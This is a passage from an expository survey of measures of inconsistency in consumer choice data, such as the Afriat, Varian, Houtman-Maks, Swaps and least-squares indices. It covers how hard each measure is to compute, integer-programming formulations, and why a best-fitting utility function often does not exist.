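- If r is exactly √1.25, the first neighbourhood reaches (4, 4), which is not strictly inside either budget. But every possible second choice is still strictly inside the first budget, which rules out everything on the second budget as the person's best bundle overall. Since (4, 4) is also on the second budget, the test rules it out too, and the data fail.
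- If r is slightly larger, the first neighbourhood includes a bundle such as (3.99, 4.02) that was not affordable on the second trip, and the data pass.

With more observations, every group of observations must contain at least one that this procedure does not rule out. Hu and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for the test and illustrate it on Choi and colleagues' 2007 portfolio experiment.

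When all the neighbourhoods have the same radius, only the longest move matters, just as only the largest budget cut matters for the Afriat index. Alice and Bob then both score about 0.42, although Bob needs five moves and Alice needs one. The least-squares index adds up the moves, so it gives them different scores.

One can also keep the bundles fixed and suppose that the consumer misread the prices. In *Relaxed Optimization*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) measure how far choices depart from the conditions for a best bundle, using a framework that covers both misperception and measurement error. In the running example, good 1 cost twice as much as good 2 on the first trip and half as much on the second. The purchases make sense if the consumer thought the price of good 1 relative to good 2 was below 0.8 on the first trip, or above 0.8 on the second. The second misreading is proportionally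 smaller, so the second purchase is again the mistake. Moving bundles and changing prices can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which purchase was the mistake.

### Least squares over utilities

*Preference Regression* (Caradonna, 2023) also uses least squares, but applies it to differences in utility instead of distances between bundles. This requires richer data. For each pair of options, the researcher learns which one the person prefers and how much compensation would make the other just as good. If utility is money plus some value for everything else, these compensation amounts equal differences in utility.

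Suppose a person prefers A to B by $6, B to C by $5 and C to A by $1. No set of utilities can match all three answers, because A would have to be both $11 better than C and $1 worse. The least-squares solution spreads the $12 discrepancy evenly, lowering each stated difference by $4. A is then $2 better than B, B is $1 better than C, and A is $3 better than C. The squared errors sum to 48. Without the amounts, the three choices form a cycle that gives no reason to favour any option, but with the amounts, we can see that the preference for C over A is the weakest.

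Caradonna shows that any such data split uniquely into a part that fits some set of utilities and a part made up of cycles. If the theory also requires, for example, that the value of apples rise at a decreasing rate, we can split the remaining error further to show how much comes from that requirement. The calculation is a standard least-squares problem with finitely many linear constraints.

Money does not always work as a measure of utility. A wealthy person may need more of it than a poor one to make up for the same loss, and some choices, such as those between lotteries, may not involve adjustable amounts of money. Caradonna therefore allows a *virtual numeraire*, a way of improving any option by α units that raises its utility by exactly α. Adding the same amount to two options must not change which one the person prefers, adding more must always be better, and for any disadvantage,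 some finite amount must make up for it.

Mixing a lottery over prizes of $1, $5 and $10 with a sure $10 improves it. Adding α units of improvement means keeping the original lottery with probability e^(−α) and paying $10 otherwise. If U is the lottery's expected utility and c is the utility of $10, this multiplies the shortfall c − U by e^(−α). The transformed utility −ln(c − U), which ranks lotteries in the same order as U, therefore rises by α. The sure $10 has to be excluded because it has no shortfall to reduce.

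This answers Varian's complaint about distance, because an error now measures how strongly the person prefers one option to another. But ordinary purchase records do not include compensation amounts, so the method cannot be applied to the running example. The numeraire also has to be chosen, and squared errors depend on the choice. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that every numerical scale for a given preference has a matching virtual numeraire, so choosing a numeraire amounts to choosing the unit of utility. On the lottery scale above, for example, the same difference in expected utility counts for more when both lotteries are close to a sure $10 than when both are far from it.

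## How hard each loss is to minimise

With two purchases, an analyst can find the best repair by trying both. With 50 purchases, there are about 10¹⁵ sets of purchases the analyst could discard, and about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders in which a utility function could rank the bundles. How practical a loss is depends on how much of this search an algorithm can skip.

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the data. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in a class called NP in polynomial time. NP includes thousands of scheduling, routing and packing problems for which nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm. Most computer scientists believe none exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so an NP-hard problem may still be easy to solve on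 many datasets.

### Purchases as a network

The losses are easiest to compare in the network that Houtman and Maks used, where each observation is a node and an arrow runs from t to s whenever qₜ is revealed preferred to qₛ. Each loss assigns a different penalty to removing the cycles that contain a strict arrow.

| Loss | How it breaks a cycle | What it charges |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat | Removes arrows with high cost ratios, using one limit for all nodes | The size of the budget cut |
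| Varian | Removes arrows with high cost ratios, using a separate limit for each node | The cuts, combined by the aggregator |
| Houtman-Maks | Deletes nodes and all their arrows | The number of nodes deleted |
| Swaps | Overrules arrows that contradict a ranking | The number or volume of better options |
| Least squares | Moves bundles until arrows disappear | The squared distances |

An arrow that lies on no cycle needs no repair. For the Houtman-Maks loss, and for the Varian loss with the sum aggregator, the analyst can therefore split the network into groups of purchases that lie on common cycles, solve each group separately and add the results. In the five-purchase example, the groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and purchase 5 can be ignored. This shortcut fails for least squares, because moving a bundle out of one budget can put it into another and create a new arrow.

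### The Afriat index in a dozen tests

The Afriat index is easy to compute. The basic step is to test GARP, and Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe how to do this with an algorithm that Stephen Warshall published in 1962. The algorithm takes each observation k in turn. Whenever a chain of arrows leads from t to k and another leads from k to s, it records that t is indirectly revealed preferred to s. The completed list is called the *transitive closure*. GARP fails if the list contains t over s for some pair in which qₛ is strictly revealed preferred to qₜ. For T observations this takes about T³ steps, or 125,000 when T is 50.

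Data that pass at one efficiency level e also pass at every lower level, so the analyst can use a binary search. The analyst tests e = 0.5, moves to 0.75 if the data pass or to 0.25 if they fail, and continues halving the interval. The error is at most (1/2)ᵐ after m tests, so ten tests bring it below 0.001.

An exact answer takes little more work, because the critical efficiency always equals one of the cost ratios, and T observations have at most T² of them. However, the data may fail GARP at the critical efficiency itself, as they do at 0.875 in the running example. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by ignoring ties. They prove that the critical efficiency is the highest cost ratio e at which the comparisons with ratios strictly below e contain no cycle.

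In the five-purchase example, the cost ratios no greater than 1 are 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.93, 0.95 and 1. If the analyst tests 0.93 first, the comparisons below that level include bundle 1 over bundle 2 and bundle 2 over bundle 1. These form a cycle, so the critical efficiency must be lower. At 0.80, only bundle 4 over bundle 3 remains. Raising the level to 0.90 adds bundle 2 over bundle 1, but there is still no cycle. The critical efficiency is therefore 0.90, which gives an Afriat index of 0.10 after three tests. With 50 observations there are at most 2,451 different ratios, so about 12 tests are enough.

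Researchers had already computed exact values of the Afriat loss, but Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues found no published exact algorithm that ran in polynomial time, and supplied one in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*. It sorts the cost ratios and repeatedly tests the middle one of those that remain. Their bound on its running time is proportional to T^2.376 log T, with the exponent coming from a fast method of multiplying matrices. With the strict comparisons of Chen and colleagues, the bound falls to T² log T once the ratios are known, because a network can be checked for cycles by repeatedly deleting a node that no arrow enters.

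The calculation stays easy if the analyst allows only *homothetic* utility functions, under which scaling two bundles by the same factor never changes their ranking. A cycle then breaks only when e falls to the geometric mean of its cost ratios, rather than to the highest ratio. In the running example this is the square root of 0.75 × 0.875, or about 0.81, so the Afriat index rises from 0.125 to 0.19. Cherchye and colleagues show that an existing algorithm for finding the cycle with the lowest average can compute this value of e in about T³ steps.

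### Why separate budget cuts are hard

Varian warned in 1990 that finding the best separate efficiency levels was "substantially more difficult" than finding a single one. The analyst can find a single level by adjusting one number until the cycles disappear, but separate levels require choosing T numbers, one for each budget, and the best value of each depends on the others. Cutting one budget can break several cycles at once, so the smallest cut that breaks one cycle may be a poor choice given the rest.

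Cherchye and colleagues prove that computing the Varian index is NP-hard by showing that it contains the *independent set problem*, which is NP-hard. An example of this problem is inviting as many guests as possible without inviting any two people who have quarrelled.

We can turn this problem into shopping data by creating one good and one purchase for each person. Person i buys one unit of good i at a price of 1. On that trip, the goods of people who have quarrelled with i cost 0.1 each, and all other goods cost 2. If two people have quarrelled, their purchases contradict each other, because each could have bought the other's good for a tenth of what they spent. To remove the contradiction, one of the two budgets has to shrink by just over 90%. A cut of that size removes every comparison based on that purchase, while a smaller cut removes none.

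The smallest repair therefore changes as few budgets as possible while changing at least one in every conflicting pair. The unchanged budgets correspond to the people on the guest list, and with the sum aggregator, the Varian index is 0.9 times the number of people left out. For example, if five people sit around a table and each has quarrelled with both neighbours, the host can invite at most two of them. Three are left out, so the index is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A fast method for computing the index would therefore also be a fast way to find the size of the largest possible guest list.

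Cherchye and colleagues extend the hardness result to every aggregator in the power family with a fixed exponent ρ of at least 1. The result does not extend to the maximum. If the analyst counts only the largest cut, the index is 0.9 whenever at least one pair has quarrelled, regardless of the other pairs. The Afriat index can therefore be easy to compute even though it is the limiting case of a family of indices that are hard to compute.

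The construction uses as many goods as purchases, so it does not show how hard the Varian index is to compute when there are only two or three goods. Halevy and colleagues say the Afriat and Houtman-Maks indices are more popular than the Varian index mainly for computational reasons.

### Deleting nodes

That popularity is a little surprising in the case of Houtman-Maks, which is also NP-hard. Finding the fewest purchases to discard is an instance of the *directed feedback vertex set problem*, which asks for the smallest set of nodes whose removal leaves a network without cycles. (This ignores exact ties, since GARP allows cycles with no strict arrow.)

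With many goods, the two problems are equivalent because purchases can produce any pattern of arrows. As in the five-purchase example, the analyst gives each purchase its own good and sets the price of another good below 1 to create an arrow and above 1 to avoid one. Boodaghians and Vetta, in *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, credit a construction of this kind to Rahul Deb and Mallesh Pai.

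An analyst who cannot find the exact answer might settle for an approximate one. How close a fast algorithm can get depends on whether we measure closeness by the number of purchases kept or the number discarded. Suppose the largest consistent subset of 100 purchases has 10 members. An algorithm that finds a consistent subset of 5 discards 95 purchases, which is within 6% of the minimum of 90, but it keeps only half as many as possible.

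The guest-list construction also applies to the number of choices kept, because its largest consistent subset is the best guest list. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best guest list, and Cherchye and colleagues conclude that the same is true of the largest consistent subset.

The known limits are weaker for the Houtman-Maks loss, which counts discarded observations. Boodaghians and Vetta report that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 1.36 of the minimum unless P = NP. If the Unique Games Conjecture, a stronger and still unproved hypothesis, is true, no such algorithm can guarantee any constant factor. The best algorithm they cite guarantees a factor proportional to log T × log log T, where T is the number of observations.

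The hardness results assume that there are enough goods. Boodaghians and Vetta show that the Houtman-Maks index can be computed in polynomial time with two goods, but is NP-hard to compute with three or more.

Their proof for two goods starts from Hugh Rose's 1958 result that, with only two goods, any inconsistent set of purchases contains two that contradict each other directly. (The earlier cycle with no contradictory pair needed three goods.) The analyst can therefore ignore longer cycles and look for the fewest purchases to remove so that no contradictory pair remains. This is the guest-list problem again, with the removed purchases as the people left out, and it is hard when the quarrels can form any pattern.

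With two goods, only some patterns of conflict between bundles are possible. Suppose one bundle conflicts with two others that do not conflict with each other. Boodaghians and Vetta show that the two others must either both have more of good 1 and less of good 2 than the first bundle, or both have less of good 1 and more of good 2. This rules out a ring of five bundles in which each conflicts only with its two neighbours. If one bundle has less of good 1 than its neighbours, then each neighbour must have more of good 1 than both bundles next to it. Bundles with less than their neighbours would have to alternate with bundles with more, which is impossible in a ring with an odd number of bundles.

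Purchases of two goods can therefore never produce a ring of five, seven or any larger odd number of bundles in which each bundle conflicts only with its two neighbours. A similar argument rules out the complementary pattern, in which each bundle conflicts with all the others except its two neighbours. Maria Chudnovsky and colleagues proved in 2006 that networks without either pattern are *perfect*, and mathematicians already had a polynomial-time method for finding the largest conflict-free set in a perfect network.

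This structure disappears with three goods. Boodaghians and Vetta encode a standard NP-hard logic problem as a drawing of points and discs in the plane, and show that purchases of three goods can reproduce any such drawing, so minimising the loss is NP-hard too. Many laboratory studies, including Choi and colleagues' portfolio experiment, avoid this difficulty because they use only two goods.

### Swaps on menus is a ranking problem

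Because the Swaps loss on menus counts better options one at a time, it depends only on pairwise totals, as the restaurant example showed. For two options a and x, let w(a, x) be the total frequency of observations in which the person chose a from a menu that also contained x. Then

S(P; f) = the sum, over all pairs in which P ranks x above a, of w(a, x).

For the diner who visited a restaurant 15 times, the totals in numbers of visits are as follows.

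| Dish ordered | Soup also on offer | Salad also on offer | Pasta also on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | – | 6 | 6 |
| Salad | 3 | – | 5 |
| Pasta | 1 | 4 | – |

When the rows and columns follow the order of the ranking, the loss is the sum of the entries below the diagonal, here 3 + 1 + 4 = 8. Minimising the Swaps loss means reordering the rows and columns together to make this sum as small as possible, which is the *linear ordering problem*. Every linear ordering problem can also be written as a Swaps problem, because choices from menus of two options can produce any table of totals. The linear ordering problem is NP-hard, so computing the Swaps index is too.

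The same problem appears in voting theory. If w(a, x) is the number of voters who rank a above x, the best ranking is the one with the fewest disagreements with voters, summed over all pairs of candidates. In 1959 John Kemeny proposed using it as the group's ranking, and in 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved that finding it is NP-hard.

Dean and Martin's minimum cost index leads to a similar problem. Shiozawa (2015), in *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test*, links it to the *feedback arc set problem*, in which one deletes arrows with the smallest possible total weight so that no cycle remains. For any ranking of the options, deleting the arrows that point from a lower option to a higher one removes every cycle, so minimising the deleted weight amounts to finding the ranking with the least weight on such arrows.

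The problem is manageable for short lists. Suppose the analyst builds a ranking from the top down. Adding pasta below soup and salad adds 1 + 4 = 5 to the loss, whichever of those two ranks higher. The analyst therefore only needs to store the order with the smallest loss for each possible set of top dishes. With 20 dishes there are about a million such sets, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings.

The non-neutral variant of the loss multiplies each total by a known penalty, so the same method works. The method fails for the positional variant because the loss from adding a dish depends on the order of the dishes above it.

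### Swaps on budgets and least squares

With budget sets, there are infinitely many utility functions to consider, but Chen and colleagues prove that minimising the Afriat, Varian or Swaps index only requires comparing rankings of the purchased bundles. For each ranking, there are well-behaved utility functions whose loss is arbitrarily close to a value that the analyst can calculate directly. For the Varian index, the efficiency level at observation t is the cost of the cheapest purchased bundle ranked at least as high as qₜ, divided by the cost of qₜ, both at the prices of t. For the Swaps index, the bundles counted as better than qₜ are the affordable ones that contain at least as much of every good as some purchased bundle ranked at least as high as qₜ.

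Each purchase's contribution to the loss again depends on which bundles rank above it, but not on their order. Building the ranking from the top down therefore works for about 20 purchases. With 50 purchases, there are about 10¹⁵ sets of top bundles, which is too many to store.

Swaps also requires measuring the better region, which is a union of overlapping triangles when there are two goods. The overlap of two such triangles is a smaller triangle, whose corner has the larger of the two original corners' quantities of each good. The analyst can therefore add the triangles' areas and subtract the overlaps. This is simple for two goods but laborious when there are many goods and many bundles rank above the chosen one.

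Minimising the Swaps index on budgets is also NP-hard. The proofs of Cherchye and colleagues do not cover this case, but it can be proved with a version of their guest-list problem. That problem is still NP-hard when everyone has quarrelled with exactly three others, and all the budget sets then have the same volume. Suppose the price of 0.1 is also replaced with a tiny one. Person i's purchase then adds nothing to the loss unless the bundle of someone who has quarrelled with i ranks above i's bundle, in which case nearly all of i's budget set is better than what i bought. The lowest loss is therefore almost exactly the volume of one budget set times the number of people left out.

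Once the analyst fixes a ranking of the purchases, the least-squares distance to the nearest consistent choices is easy to find. Each corrected bundle must stay on its own budget line and, at the prices of every trip whose purchase ranks lower, must cost at least that trip's full budget. These constraints are linear, so standard methods can quickly find the closest bundle for each purchase separately.

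In the running example, the two possible rankings give the losses of 1.25 and 5 found earlier. The hard part is choosing between rankings when there are many.

An algorithm that only makes small improvements may miss the smallest loss. The data become consistent if the first bundle moves to (3.99, 4.02) or if the second moves to (4.02, 3.99), but the dataset halfway between these two repairs violates GARP. An algorithm that starts near the second repair can therefore stop at a loss of about 5, even though a loss of 1.25 is possible.

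### Integer programming

Researchers now usually solve the hard cases with general-purpose software for *mixed-integer linear programming*, which minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. *Computing Revealed Preference Goodness of fit Measures with Integer Programming* (Demuynck and Rehbeck, 2023) formulates the Houtman-Maks index, the minimum cost index and the Varian index with the mean as aggregator in this way.

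The mixed-integer version of GARP that Demuynck and Hjertstrand set out shows how such a programme works. It has three kinds of variables once each observation also has its own efficiency level:

- uₜ, between 0 and 1, is the utility of the bundle bought at t.
- eₜ, between 0 and 1, is the efficiency level at t.
- Xₜₛ is 1 if uₜ is at least uₛ, and 0 otherwise.

The programme for the Varian index with the sum aggregator is then to minimise Σ (1 − eₜ) subject to four constraints for every pair of different observations t and s:

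1. uₜ − uₛ < Xₜₛ
2. Xₜₛ − 1 ≤ uₜ − uₛ
3. eₜ pₜ·qₜ − pₜ·qₛ < Aₜ Xₜₛ
4. eₛ pₛ·qₛ − pₛ·qₜ ≤ Aₛ (1 − Xₜₛ)

Here Aₜ is any fixed number larger than the amount spent at t. The first two constraints make Xₜₛ equal 1 if qₜ has at least as much utility as qₛ, and 0 otherwise. If the reduced budget at t could still have bought qₛ, the left-hand side of the third constraint is zero or positive, so Xₜₛ must be 1 and qₜ must have at least as much utility as qₛ. The fourth ensures that if qₜ has at least as much utility as qₛ, buying qₜ at s would have cost at least the reduced budget at s. Together, the constraints ensure that the data satisfy GARP at the chosen efficiency levels.

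In the running example, u₁ = 0.5, u₂ = 0, e₁ = 1 and e₂ = 0.87 satisfy all four constraints, with X₁₂ = 1 and X₂₁ = 0. The third constraint requires 12e₂ to be strictly less than 10.5. Since software cannot handle strict inequalities, the analyst replaces each one with a weak inequality that includes a small margin, so the computed index is slightly above the true value of 0.125.

Small changes adapt this programme to other losses. If each eₜ must be either 0 or 1, the minimum is the Houtman-Maks index. If the corrected bundles become variables and the efficiency levels stay at 1, the constraints are still linear, and minimising squared distances gives the least-squares index. The least-squares objective is quadratic, so it needs slightly different software. Demuynck and Rehbeck also give linear programmes for finding the smallest measurement errors in spending, prices or quantities that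 would explain the data. They extend their methods to budgets with curved boundaries.

To solve such a programme, the software first lets each Xₜₛ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the loss. It then picks one of these variables, tries both 0 and 1, and repeats this in each branch. It abandons a branch when the bound there is no better than the best solution found so far. This takes exponential time in the worst case, and 50 purchases require 2,450 yes-or-no variables.

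Typical datasets are much easier than the worst case. Demuynck and Rehbeck computed each of their measures in less than three seconds on experimental data from earlier studies. Chen and colleagues used the same approach to compute the Varian and Houtman-Maks indices for households with 39 to 52 observations each. The developers of prefgraph, an open-source software package, report that an exact programme for the Houtman-Maks index takes a few seconds with 100 observations. They treat the exact programme as infeasible for larger datasets and use an approximation instead.

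On one dataset with 100 observations, that approximation discarded 97 when discarding 3 was enough. An analyst who relied on it would have mistaken an almost perfectly consistent person for someone choosing at random. The approximation works on the transitive closure, in which any two purchases on a common cycle appear to contradict each other directly, so it keeps only one purchase from each group linked by cycles.

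Jan Heufer and Per Hjertstrand's *Consistent Subsets* (2015) gives feasible ways to compute the Houtman-Maks index, and Hjertstrand worked on the problem again with Marcos Demetry in 2023. Mononen's *Computing and comparing measures of rationality* (2023) gives methods for computing the most widely used measures and the statistical significance of violations. Faster computation also allowed a comparison of the measures' accuracy in simulations, where a new type of measure that combines the number of violations with their size outperformed the others.

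## Why a best-fitting utility function may not exist

In the running example, an integer programme for the Varian index computes a loss slightly above 0.125, however small a margin the analyst gives it. No well-behaved utility function has a loss of exactly 0.125. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever the data violate GARP, the Varian, Swaps and least-squares losses have no minimiser among well-behaved functions, and the Afriat loss has one only in rare cases. The Houtman-Maks loss always has one, but its index can jump, for the same reason that the other losses can lack a minimiser.

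### Consistent data with an inconsistent limit

In the earlier variant of the running example, the first purchase is (4, 4), where the two budget lines cross. The data violate GARP through a weak cycle, because (4, 4) would have cost exactly 12 on the second trip, the amount spent on that trip.

If the first purchase shifts slightly along its budget line, to (4 − 1/(3n), 4 + 2/(3n)) for some positive whole number n, it still costs 12 at prices (2, 1) but costs 12 + 1/n at prices (1, 2). The consumer could not have afforded it on the second trip, so the cycle disappears and the data satisfy GARP for every n. The shifted bundle is about (3.67, 4.67) when n is 1 and about (3.9997, 4.0007) when n is 1,000. As n grows, these consistent datasets get arbitrarily close to the inconsistent one. The datasets that satisfy GARP therefore do not form a *closed* set, meaning one that contains the limit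 of every convergent sequence of its members.

Accuracy and continuity are natural properties to want in an inconsistency index, but no index for well-behaved functions can have both. An index is *accurate* if it is zero only when some admitted utility function rationalises the data. It is *continuous* if, for a fixed number of observations, small changes in prices and quantities cause only small changes in the index. Every dataset in the sequence satisfies GARP, so an index with both properties would be zero for each of them and, by continuity, zero for the limit. But the limit violates GARP, so an accurate index must be positive there.

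James Andreoni and John Miller had already pointed out that the Afriat index can be zero when GARP fails, and Raymond Fisman, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits had noted that the Houtman-Maks index is discontinuous. Chen and colleagues proved that no index can avoid both defects.

One reason is that consistency depends only on the signs of the cost differences, as He and Hu showed. In the sequence above, the difference for the first bundle on the second trip is 1/n, which shrinks smoothly towards zero but changes sign only at the limit. An index that uses only the signs, such as the Houtman-Maks index, has to jump at the limit to register the violation.

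The example has only two purchases, but Chen and colleagues show that any dataset whose cycles are all weak is the limit of consistent datasets with the same budgets. Their proof adds one purchase at a time:

1. If no cycle is strong, there is at least one bundle to which no other bundle is strictly revealed preferred. Otherwise the analyst could follow strict links backwards until they formed a cycle.
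2. Set this purchase aside, and suppose that tiny shifts have already made the others consistent, so that some well-behaved function U rationalises them.
3. Let x be the best bundle on the remaining budget according to U. Move the bundle that was set aside a tiny fraction of the way towards x.

The whole dataset is now consistent. If the shifted bundle belonged to a cycle that violates GARP, then on some other trip it would have cost no more than the consumer spent. The original bundle would have cost at least that amount, by the choice made in the first step. Since the shifted bundle lies between the original and x, x must have been affordable on that trip too. Replacing the shifted bundle with x would therefore leave the violation in place, which is impossible because U rationalises the data that include x.

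In the example, (4, 4) is the bundle to set aside. The function a + 2b rationalises the other purchase, and its best bundle on the first budget is (0, 12). Moving (4, 4) one twelfth of the way towards (0, 12) gives the bundle for n = 1.

### Which property each index gives up

A weaker form of accuracy is compatible with continuity. An index is *essentially accurate* if, whenever it is zero, arbitrarily small changes to the purchased bundles can make the data consistent without changing the budgets. For well-behaved functions, this means the index must be positive whenever the data contain a strong cycle. The proof above shows that small changes can remove weak cycles, but they cannot remove a strong one, because at every link the bundle passed over cost strictly less than the bundle bought.

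Chen and colleagues prove that the Afriat, Varian, Swaps and least-squares indices are continuous and essentially accurate, while the Houtman-Maks index is accurate but discontinuous. In the table, the first purchase moves along its budget line while the second stays fixed at (2, 5).

| First bundle | GARP | Afriat | Swaps | Least squares | Houtman-Maks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.99, 4.02) | Holds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
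| (4, 4) | Fails, weak cycle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (4.01, 3.98) | Fails, strong cycle | 0.0025 | 0.000225 | 0.0005 | 1 |
| (4.5, 3) | Fails, strong cycle | 0.125 | 0.5625 | 1.25 | 1 |

The Varian index with the sum aggregator equals the Afriat index in every row.

A strong cycle guarantees a positive Afriat index because no utility function can rank the chosen bundle above the cheaper one on every link. On any link where a function fails to do so, its loss is at least the proportional saving from buying the cheaper bundle. Every function's loss is therefore at least the smallest saving in the cycle. In a weak cycle the smallest saving is zero, so this bound no longer guarantees a positive index.

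The money pump index is accurate and discontinuous, like the Houtman-Maks index. If the first purchase is (4, 4), a trader could make a profit of 3 on spending of 24, so the index is 12.5%. If the first purchase is (3.99, 4.02) instead, the possible profit falls only to 2.97, but the index drops to zero because it counts profits only from cycles that violate GARP. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) considers such jumps unattractive in a penalty for inconsistent choices by language models, and prefers the Afriat index despite its inaccuracy.

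Andrews also gives a way to avoid the inaccuracy. Suppose an experimenter draws each trip's prices independently from continuous distributions, with income either fixed or drawn independently of prices. Suppose also that each choice uses up the budget and depends only on that trip's prices and income. Then, with probability one, the Afriat index is zero exactly when the data satisfy GARP. This is because a link that is revealed but not strict requires another bundle to cost exactly the amount spent, which has probability zero under random prices.

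This solution suits laboratory experiments, but elsewhere ties can arise by design. Suppose a government adjusts a pension after prices change so that the pensioner's old bundle costs exactly the new income. The data with (4, 4) are an example, since an income of 12 at the new prices (1, 2) is just enough to buy (4, 4) again. If the pensioner switches to a bundle that would have been cheaper than the old one at the old prices, the two choices form a weak cycle.

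Random prices also don't solve the problem of near ties. The first and third rows of the table describe almost identical shoppers. The Houtman-Maks index rates one as perfectly consistent but requires removing half of the other's data, while their Afriat indices differ by a quarter of a percentage point. If many households in a study are close to a weak cycle, the estimated relationship between consistency and a variable such as wealth may depend on which kind of index the researcher uses.

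Chen and colleagues see no principled way to choose between accuracy and continuity. In favour of accuracy, they point out that a weak cycle is a real violation. Every well-behaved function implies that the consumer wasted some money, and if the consumer repeats the purchases, the losses under any given function add up. A continuous index also cannot distinguish a person with dozens of weak cycles from one with none. But a difference of 0.02 units may just be rounding. Researchers who work with scanner data usually combine many products into a few goods with average prices, so they cannot know which side of a near tie a household was on. For such data, continuity seems more useful.

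### Why the minimum is out of reach

A loss function is accurate if it is zero only when the given utility function rationalises the data, and all five losses are accurate. An accurate loss cannot both have a minimiser for every dataset and produce a continuous index. Suppose it has a minimiser for every dataset. If the data violate GARP, the minimiser does not rationalise them, so its loss is positive. The index equals this loss, so the index is accurate, and an accurate index cannot be continuous.

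In the weak cycle, with (4, 4) as the first purchase, the Afriat index is zero, but no well-behaved function has a loss of zero. A function that ranks (2, 5) at least as high as (4, 4) has a loss of at least 0.25, because (2, 5) would have cost 9 instead of 12 on the first trip. By continuity, a function that ranks (4, 4) higher also ranks some slightly smaller bundle above (2, 5). That bundle would have cost less than 12 on the second trip, so the loss is positive.

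The loss can still come as close to zero as the analyst likes. For any small positive number δ, the function

U(a, b) = the smaller of 2a + b − 9 and 3 + (a + 2b − 12)/(4δ)

has an Afriat loss of δ. It gives (4, 4) a utility of 3 and (2, 5) a utility of 0. As δ shrinks, the second expression becomes steeper, so utility falls ever more abruptly just below the second budget line. In the limit there would be a cliff along that line, which a continuous function cannot have.

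Allowing discontinuous utility functions would not solve the problem, because the Afriat loss would no longer be accurate. Some of these functions would have a loss of zero on data that violate GARP, even though no utility function that rises with every quantity can rationalise such data.

For the Varian and Swaps losses, the same difficulty arises with every violation of GARP, including strong cycles. In the original running example, a candidate function can treat the two purchases in three ways:

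- If it ranks (4.5, 3) above (2, 5), it also ranks a slightly smaller bundle above (2, 5). On the second trip that bundle would have cost less than 10.5, so the Varian loss with the sum aggregator exceeds 0.125. A function that falls more steeply just below (4.5, 3) does better.
- If it ranks the two bundles equally, both purchases count as mistakes and the loss is at least 0.375. Breaking the tie in favour of (4.5, 3) lowers it.
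- If it ranks (2, 5) higher, the loss exceeds 0.25.

When choices violate GARP, there is always a better-fitting function. In their general proof, Chen and colleagues use the fact that every well-behaved function then contradicts at least one revealed preference between purchased bundles. Either it ranks an affordable bundle above the chosen one, or it ranks a strictly cheaper bundle equal to the chosen one. In the first case a steeper function fits better, and in the second breaking the tie improves the fit. The same is true for the Swaps loss, because the slightly smaller bundles add to the area of better ones.

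The Afriat loss is an exception to the second case because it depends only on the worst purchase. Suppose a consumer buys (5, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2), spending 12 each time. The other bundle would have cost 9 on each trip, so both cost ratios are 0.75 and the Afriat index is 0.25. The function that assigns each bundle (a, b) the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b gives both purchases a utility of 9. It implies 25% waste on each trip, so its Afriat loss is 0.25. This equals the index, so the function is a minimiser. Its Varian loss with the sum aggregator is 0.50, twice the Varian index, because that loss adds the waste from both trips.

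The Afriat loss has a minimiser exactly when the data satisfy GARP at the critical efficiency itself. The symmetric example does, because neither link is strict at an efficiency of 0.75, but the running example does not, because its first link is still strict at 0.875. If the first purchase in the symmetric example is changed slightly, to (5.01, 1.98), the cost ratios become 0.75 and 0.7475, and there is no longer a minimiser. Chen and colleagues prove that, among datasets that violate GARP, those with an Afriat minimiser are rare in the sense that, even together with all their limits, they do not fill any region, however small. Experiments with round numbers can still produce equal cost ratios. In the experiment by Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, the conflict that determines subject 12's Afriat index has a cost ratio of 7/8 in both directions.

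With least squares, there is no minimiser because no consistent point is nearest to the original purchase, just as there is no smallest number greater than 4. The first bundle has to move just beyond (4, 4), and whatever point the analyst picks there, the point halfway between it and (4, 4) is also consistent and closer to the original purchase.

### How much the missing minimiser matters

This problem affects most real datasets. Of the 267 households whose drink purchases Chen and colleagues studied, only 16 satisfied GARP. The other 94% have no best-fitting well-behaved utility function under the Varian, Swaps or least-squares loss.

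It hardly matters for measuring inconsistency if no best-fitting utility function exists. Polisson and Quah's interpretation of the critical efficiency already allows for a small tolerance. The households in the drinks study spent about $22 every two weeks, so a tolerance of 0.1% is about two cents, which is unlikely to matter in any application of the index.

The choice of preference can be more sensitive, but some conclusions hold for every function that fits reasonably well. In the running example, any well-behaved function with a Varian loss of at most 0.25 under the sum aggregator ranks (4.5, 3) above (2, 5), so the analyst can make that comparison without getting close to the infimum of 0.125. Chen and colleagues base their robust preferences on this kind of agreement.

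Other features of the fitted function keep changing as δ shrinks. In the family with a weak cycle, when δ is 0.01, the function ranks (3.96, 3.96) equal to (2, 5), so a person with (4, 4) who loses 0.04 units of each good is exactly as well off as with (2, 5). When δ is 0.001, a loss of only 0.004 units of each good has the same effect. An analyst who used the fitted function to compensate this person for a small loss would get an answer that depended on the value of δ at which the software stopped.

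Any well-behaved function with an Afriat loss of 0.01 or less has the same fault, not just those in that particular family. It must rank (3.96, 3.96) no higher than (2, 5), because (3.96, 3.96) would have cost 11.88 on the second trip, 1% less than the consumer spent. It must also rank (4, 4) at least as high as (2.9, 5.9), which would have cost 11.70 on the first trip. Losing 1% of each good from (4, 4) must therefore lower utility at least as much as moving from (2.9, 5.9) to (2, 5), a loss of 31% of one good and 15% of the other. Few people have such preferences. The function becomes less believable as its loss approaches zero, which is a good reason not to treat the result of minimising the loss as a description of the consumer's preferences.

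### Continuity in frequencies and in quantities

The Houtman-Maks index satisfies Apesteguia and Ballester's continuity axiom, and the Afriat index does not. This does not contradict the results of Chen and colleagues, because the axiom concerns how often each choice occurs, while Chen and colleagues fix the number of purchases and vary the prices and quantities.

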